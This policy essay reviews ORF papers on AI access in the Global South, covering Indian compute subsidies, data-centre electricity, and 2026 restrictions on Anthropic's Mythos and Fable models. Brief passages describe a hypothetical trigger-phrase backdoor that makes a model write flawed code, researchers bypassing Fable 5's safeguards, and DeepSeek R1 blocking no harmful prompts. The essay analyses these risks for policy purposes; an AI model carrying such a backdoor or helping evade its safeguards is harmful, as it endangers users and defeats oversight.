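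In response, the government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. In the latest round, it will also buy five years of GPU time in advance and allocate it as people apply. The advance purchase gives suppliers a steady income but leaves the public with the risk that the hours go unused or the chips become outdated before the five years are up.

Compute takes over 40% of the mission's budget. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the money should go to data in India's languages, because nobody else will pay for it and competition would make compute cheaper anyway. That is a good argument about the long run. But Yadav points out that war in the Gulf has disrupted supplies of the helium that chipmakers need, and the resulting shortage of memory for AI chips could last into 2027.

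Raymond Ononiwu, whose company builds AI infrastructure in Africa, makes a related case in Singh and Ononiwu (2026), *An African Perspective for Building AI for Global South*. Ononiwu compares training a model to inventing an engine, and inference (running the finished model) to operating a transport system every day. Most countries need the transport system and can buy the engine, so Ononiwu argues that they should spend on reliable power, connectivity, shared compute and trials in health, farming and education, and ignore prestige projects without a clear use. Ononiwu sells some of what this advice recommends, but the distinction is sound. Following the advice would also make a country's compute bill smaller and easier to predict, though the country would still depend as much on whoever makes the models.

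### Concentration inside India

ORF's writers apply the concentration argument mainly to countries. Yadav's article names American cloud companies and state-backed investors in the Gulf and East Asia, and praises the IndiaAI Mission as a precedent, but does not mention the Indian companies that supply it. Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta accounted for most of the 34,333 GPUs procured by mid-2025, according to *Govt Spending on AI Makes India a Draw for Cloud Firms* (Das 2025). Communications Today reported that Yotta, part of the Hiranandani property group, had been assigned 9,216 GPUs, about half the total, when commitments stood at 18,693.

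PIB, the Indian government's press office, says that advanced AI infrastructure in many countries is "concentrated in the hands of a few corporations" and that India is building a different model. India's model does differ, but less than PIB implies. The government influences the price and decides who qualifies for the subsidy, so Jio can't simply refuse a university or charge it whatever it likes, and the mission has 15 approved suppliers. But a few large business groups still own most of the machines, and permission to sell abroad will let them use those machines for ordinary commercial business.

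Reliance, Jio's parent, is ORF's largest donor. Nothing suggests that this is why Yadav left out the Indian companies, and an article organized by country would tend to omit them anyway. The omission still weakens the argument, because if depending on a few suppliers is bad for a start-up in Lagos, it is also bad for one in Lucknow, even if the suppliers are Indian.

### A BRICS compute hub and a scientific panel

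In *Bridging the AI Divide* (2025), Anit Mukherjee of ORF America proposes that developing countries pool their resources through BRICS. A BRICS AI Compute Hub would let members jointly develop models and applications suited to their own economies, languages and cultures. Member governments and the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries set up in 2015, would fund the hub.

A shared hub could leave fewer chips idle, since demand might be high in one country when it is low in another. India's unused GPUs could cover Gitau's estimate for Africa many times over, so BRICS might do better to start by renting existing capacity than by building a data centre. The delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds that Seow warned make it impractical to share compute between India and Indonesia matter for a live voice service, but hardly at all for a training run that takes weeks. Laws that keep data inside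 a country's borders could be a bigger obstacle than distance.

Paying for the hub would be harder. The New Development Bank mainly lends, so users or governments would have to repay it, and the users who most need the hub are the least able to pay. The United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China and Russia, might also not allow those chips into a facility that both countries could use. Mukherjee's examples of likely partners are Brazil, India, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). This list avoids the problem by leaving out China and Russia, two founding members of BRICS.

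Mukherjee also wants a permanent scientific panel on AI, based in the Global South and modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. The UN has since created a similar one. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts to publish a yearly assessment of AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The panel has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and it meets much of the demand for representation. Mukherjee's version would differ mainly in being based in the Global South and focusing more on developing countries. Those differences could matter for choosing topics and training young researchers, but a second panel would compete with the first for experts and for governments' attention.

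### Electricity

All of these plans need electricity. In the same issue of ORF Global Quarterly as Yadav's article, Andreas Kuehn of ORF America and Cauvery Ganapathy of ORF Middle East describe a data centre in Kenya that the Emirati company G42 and its partner EcoCloud planned to open at 100 megawatts (MW) and expand to 1 gigawatt (GW). At full size, it would need about a third as much electricity as Kenya's grid supplies, which is about 3 GW, and the project has stalled over worries about the strain. The first stage would have needed only about 3% as much as the grid supplies, which would have been far easier to absorb. The developers also meant to use geothermal energy, so the effect on other electricity users would depend on how much new generation they built.

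Kuehn and Ganapathy add that 666 million people worldwide have no electricity, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Most lack power lines as well as generation, so cancelling a data centre would not connect them. Data centres compete with electrification for public money, engineers and land. A large customer that pays its bills can help finance a stronger grid, but if the utility spreads the cost of new lines across all its customers, poor households subsidise the data centre.

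Kuehn and Ganapathy's most striking comparison, that a planned 5 GW campus in the UAE would use more electricity than the entire country, is wrong. They put the campus's use at 49.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Five gigawatts running continuously for a year comes to 43.8 TWh, though cooling might explain the difference if the 5 GW covers only the computers. But they also write that the Barakah nuclear plant produces a quarter of the UAE's electricity, and its operator puts the plant's output at about 40 TWh a year. The country must therefore generate around 160 TWh, and the campus would use somewhat less than a third of that, which is still an extraordinary amount for one site.

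Forecasts of data centre capacity need similar care. A table in the full issue of *Energy and Tech* (Stirling and Karacsony, 2026) gives the UAE 676 MW of capacity in 2030, although the accompanying article describes a 1 GW cluster planned for Abu Dhabi. The table's figures, which come from a market research firm, show India's capacity more than tripling to 15 GW by 2031.

ORF's writers disagree about how quickly electricity could become an advantage. Prasanna (2026), in *Grids Will Decide the Global South's AI Future*, calls affordable, reliable and clean power the central constraint, but argues that developing countries could skip large central power stations. They could build data centres next to solar and wind farms, add batteries and let technology companies buy electricity directly from the developers, as Vietnam does. Kuehn and Ganapathy expect new data centres to rely on the existing,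 mostly fossil-fuelled supply for the next few years, because power plants and transmission lines take longer to build.

Cheap power alone is not enough, either. Ononiwu puts the price in Ethiopia at about three US cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly a third of the price in Virginia, the hub of the American data centre industry. But Ethiopia has only one national fibre carrier, so a single failure in its network could cut a data centre off from its customers. Ononiwu's company is building in Rwanda, where electricity costs about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

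## Dependence on American and Chinese models

Even a country with plenty of chips and power needs a model to run on them. The strongest models come from American companies, followed by Chinese ones. In 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could cut off access to American models. Siddharth Yadav had already argued in *After Project Glasswing*, which ORF Middle East published in May 2026, that governments should protect their ability to change suppliers.

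### How access opened and closed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and did not release it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to launch partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase and to roughly 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026). The partners were to repair flaws before attackers got a comparable tool.

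The first group apparently included no Indian company, according to Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that within ten days the payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs were pressing Anthropic to let them test their own systems. According to Yadav, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called an emergency meeting on 23 April with the central bank, CERT-In (the government's computer emergency team) and the body that runs UPI. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns* says Sitharaman also told banks to coordinate their defences, and describes talks with Washington and Anthropic.

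Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. The White House objected on grounds of security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied, "Compute is not a constraint," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Yadav writes that the White House blocked the expansion, but the White House only delayed it by about a month. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government, Anthropic added some 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

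Yadav, in ORF Global Quarterly, dates India's access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to late May, but Indian officials confirmed it on 3 June, and only for fewer than ten organisations in cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). The big Indian IT companies were not among them. NDTV's *India joins select countries with access to Anthropics' Claude Mythos Preview* names seven countries in the new group, and India is the only developing one.

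A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block dangerous requests, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complied by shutting both models down for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models kept working.

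The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune reported that the US commerce secretary had confirmed the change. Mythos 5 returned first to some US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. Yadav's July article covers the order but not its lifting, so readers could easily think the ban was still in force.

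India's own cyber agency, CERT-In, waited much longer. In July S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, said India was still negotiating for access and that CERT-In was practising on substitutes with an estimated 60% to 70% of Mythos's capability, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). CERT-In had the model by early November, seven months after its launch. Officials said they would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

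As of December 2026, people in India and other countries that Anthropic serves can pay to use Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. Its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, is open only to organisations that pass the company's vetting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic did not name the countries in its June expansion, so it is unclear how many African or Latin American organisations, if any, have access to a Mythos model.

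### Yadav's argument for an exit option

When Yadav wrote the May essay, no company outside the United States had publicly joined Glasswing. Germany's central bank was asking for European access, and a Singaporean minister had told parliament not to assume that the government would always get new models early. Neither the central bank nor Singapore's government could compel a private American company to supply what they thought their banks needed. Yadav concludes that access to frontier models has become a question of sovereignty.

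China offers an alternative to American models. On 24 April the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models with open weights, at about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. An American government testing centre estimated that they were roughly eight months behind the best US models. Yadav argues that such models can compete without matching the best American ones, because they already handle most business work and buyers choose on price once a model is good enough.

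The essay's evidence for this is mostly about popularity. Chinese models handled over 45% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models, up from under 2% in October 2024. But people who shop there probably care more about price than a bank or a ministry does. Yadav doesn't list any business tasks or give test results for them.

Yadav writes that the buyer's choice is "not between dependency and sovereignty but between two kinds of dependencies". Washington might withdraw American models. Buyers of Chinese models may face American scrutiny, as Huawei's customers did over 5G networks, and nobody outside their developers knows exactly what went into the models.

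That last problem remains even when the weights are public. An open-weight model is essentially a file of billions of numbers, which a program adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts its training text well. The text shapes the numbers, but the file contains no record of it. A researcher can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, but can't recover the whole collection or find out which answers the developer rewarded later in training.

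Hidden flaws are also hard to rule out. A developer could train a model to write sound code except when a certain phrase appears in the request. Nobody can test every phrase, and researchers can't yet interpret a model's weights well enough to find such a rule reliably. However, Yadav cites no case of a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model, and closed American models are even harder for outsiders to examine.

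Yadav understates the value of open weights in saying that they merely move the opacity from the vendor to the model. A ministry with its own copy can test it for as long as it likes and keep its data in the country. Most importantly, it can keep using the model after a foreign government cuts off access. Washington shut off Fable 5 in an evening, but it could not shut off a copy of DeepSeek V4 on a server in Nairobi. The ministry would still depend on foreign developers for the next version.

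Yadav advises planning for an exit from the start, because what matters is "how to retain the option to adopt a different one". In a later chapter, published in ORF Middle East's *Shifting Sands*, Yadav argues that middle powers can't expect sovereignty over chips and underlying models any time soon. They should therefore spread their purchases to avoid relying on one vendor, and control where their data sits, how they adapt models and who governs their use.

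Neither piece explains how to do this. As an illustration that is not ORF's, suppose a state-owned bank uses an American model to answer customers in Hindi and Tamil. To be able to leave, the bank would need:

- its documents, instructions and past answers in ordinary formats on its own storage. If it has trained the supplier's model further on its own examples, it usually can't take that model away, but it can take the examples;
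- software that sends requests through a common interface, so that changing models means changing a setting and not rewriting the application;
- a second model that it has already tried on real customers' questions, with chips reserved to run it. Instructions written for one model often work badly with another, so the bank might send the backup a tenth of its traffic every month.

The second model should also come from a different country. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, so a bank with contracts at both companies could have lost access to the newest models of both at once. Local servers don't solve this problem either. Anthropic now runs some Claude models in India through Amazon's cloud, according to Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home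 In India*, which keeps customers' data in the country, but Anthropic must still obey American orders. An open-weight model on Indian machines is a better backup, and the IndiaAI Mission's idle chips could run one, since many of them are better suited to running models than to training them.

The June shutdown was a small natural test of how easily users can switch models. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) reports in *Explained* that the start-up Lindy moved all of its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, so some companies can switch quickly. However, Lindy could have stayed with Anthropic's older models, and price may have mattered as much as access. CERT-In's substitutes were much further from what it wanted. Switching is easier and more satisfactory for ordinary work than for the specialised work that first made governments anxious.

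### ORF's earlier readings of DeepSeek

Yadav's position combines two earlier ones at ORF. One is from Rahul Batra's *Global AI's 'DeepSeek Moment'* (2025), which was written four months after DeepSeek released R1, its first widely noticed model, and was mostly hopeful. R1 cost US$2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with US$60 for OpenAI's o1. Batra argued that most consumers in countries like India don't need a very powerful model for everyday use, and that small models could run on phones and ordinary computers. He concluded that India should build small models for particular languages and industries as well as buy more chips.

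Six months later, in *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation*, Nandi and Balasubramani (2025) were alarmed by the same low cost. India had become DeepSeek's second-largest market, with 20% of its monthly users. They argue that start-ups that build on DeepSeek will find it expensive to leave, which will hold back domestic models. They also report a test in which 114 of R1's 125 answers on geopolitical questions leaned towards China, and another in which R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, while Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 96% and 86% of the time.

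The two papers also differ on the cost of R1. Batra mentions doubts about DeepSeek's figure of under US$6 million but concludes that the company got remarkable results with a fiftieth of the resources. Nandi and Balasubramani cite an industry estimate of about US$1.6 billion for servers alone. Their figure covers much more than one training run, but it is the better guide for a government considering whether it could build its own DeepSeek.

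Batra is more precise about data than Nandi and Balasubramani. DeepSeek's app stores what users type on servers in China, whereas a downloaded model leaves the data wherever the buyer runs it. Nandi and Balasubramani don't make this distinction clearly when they warn that China could gather economic intelligence if DeepSeek became entrenched in foreign banks and hospitals. That risk is a good reason to keep the app out of a ministry, but a weaker reason to refuse a downloaded model. Their warning about switching costs also looks too strong for simple uses, given how fast Lindy switched. It fits better where a company has trained a model further and built products around how it behaves.

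### Whether open models are still good enough

The best open-weight models are still Chinese and still some months behind the best closed models. This lag hardly matters for a fixed task, because a model that could summarise a loan file acceptably in April still can in December. Yadav's claim therefore holds for a great deal of drafting, sorting and question answering. The essay gives no evidence on whether it holds in Hausa or Santhali.

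The argument holds less well for work that AI has only just begun to do. The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is as good as a professional's. According to Anthropic, its Fable 5.1 model scored 17.9%, and the successor it released in November scored 41.3%. When one version can make that much difference, being eight months behind matters. A model that would have been impressive in the spring may not be enough for an Indian outsourcing company whose competitors use the newest ones. Security work has the same problem, because defenders' tools have to keep up with attackers' tools.

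The lag may also grow. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. If they lose that access, they may take longer to release each new model.

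As a rough calculation, suppose a country relies on such a lab and each new model arrives eight months behind the American frontier. Just before each new release, the country's users would be 14 months behind if the lab releases a model every six months, or 20 months behind if it releases one a year.

That bad case may not happen. Nandi and Balasubramani note that DeepSeek's leaders called chip controls a critical handicap before this rule, and the company kept releasing strong models anyway. Beijing could also cut the supply of models. Batra expected China to become more careful about which models its companies release abroad as the models grow more powerful. Either way, copies that people have already downloaded will keep working, so the exit option would get worse with time but not vanish.

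### Access against safety

There is a serious case for restricting a model like Mythos. Attackers as well as defenders can use it to find software flaws, and finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching them is now the bottleneck. If everyone had got the model in April, attackers could have used it before most of these flaws were fixed. A developing country with old software and few security engineers might have suffered more from that than from being given access late. Switzerland's financial regulator similarly warned that uncontrolled access to such models would itself be a systemic risk.

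Restricting access only delays the spread of such models. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and that they might release them without safeguards. An open-weight release would be the hardest to control, because nobody can recall the model and anyone with a copy can train away its safeguards. Such a release would finally give developing countries equal access, but it would give criminals access on the same day, which is awkward for ORF's case.

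The case for restriction also supports bringing in more defenders from developing countries during the head start. Infosys has been looking for ways to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Fixing a product like that protects every bank that uses it, including banks in countries without access to Mythos.

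The June order is much harder to defend than Glasswing. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get from China. The order also sorted users by nationality, which is weak evidence of whether they are dangerous.

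The three ORF papers only partly answer the security case. Batra addresses the case most directly, conceding that open release of advanced models favours attackers over defenders, but the paper's recommendations for India don't deal with the problem. Nandi and Balasubramani treat weak safeguards as a reason to be careful with DeepSeek. Yadav calls Glasswing part containment and part marketing, mentions the Swiss warning, and returns to sovereignty. None of the papers proposes a rule for who should get a dangerous model.

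Anthropic has offered a partial solution. Since August, its business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest repairs, but not to give the model other instructions, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A hospital in Lagos mostly needs the repair, and this service would provide it at much lower risk than direct access to the model. The service would not increase sovereignty, because an American company still runs the scan and the US government could still stop it.

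Developing countries could ask for published rules on who can use the full model, based on what an organisation protects and how well it can guard the model. The United States could grant that more easily than a general right of access, and an agency like CERT-In would at least know how to qualify.
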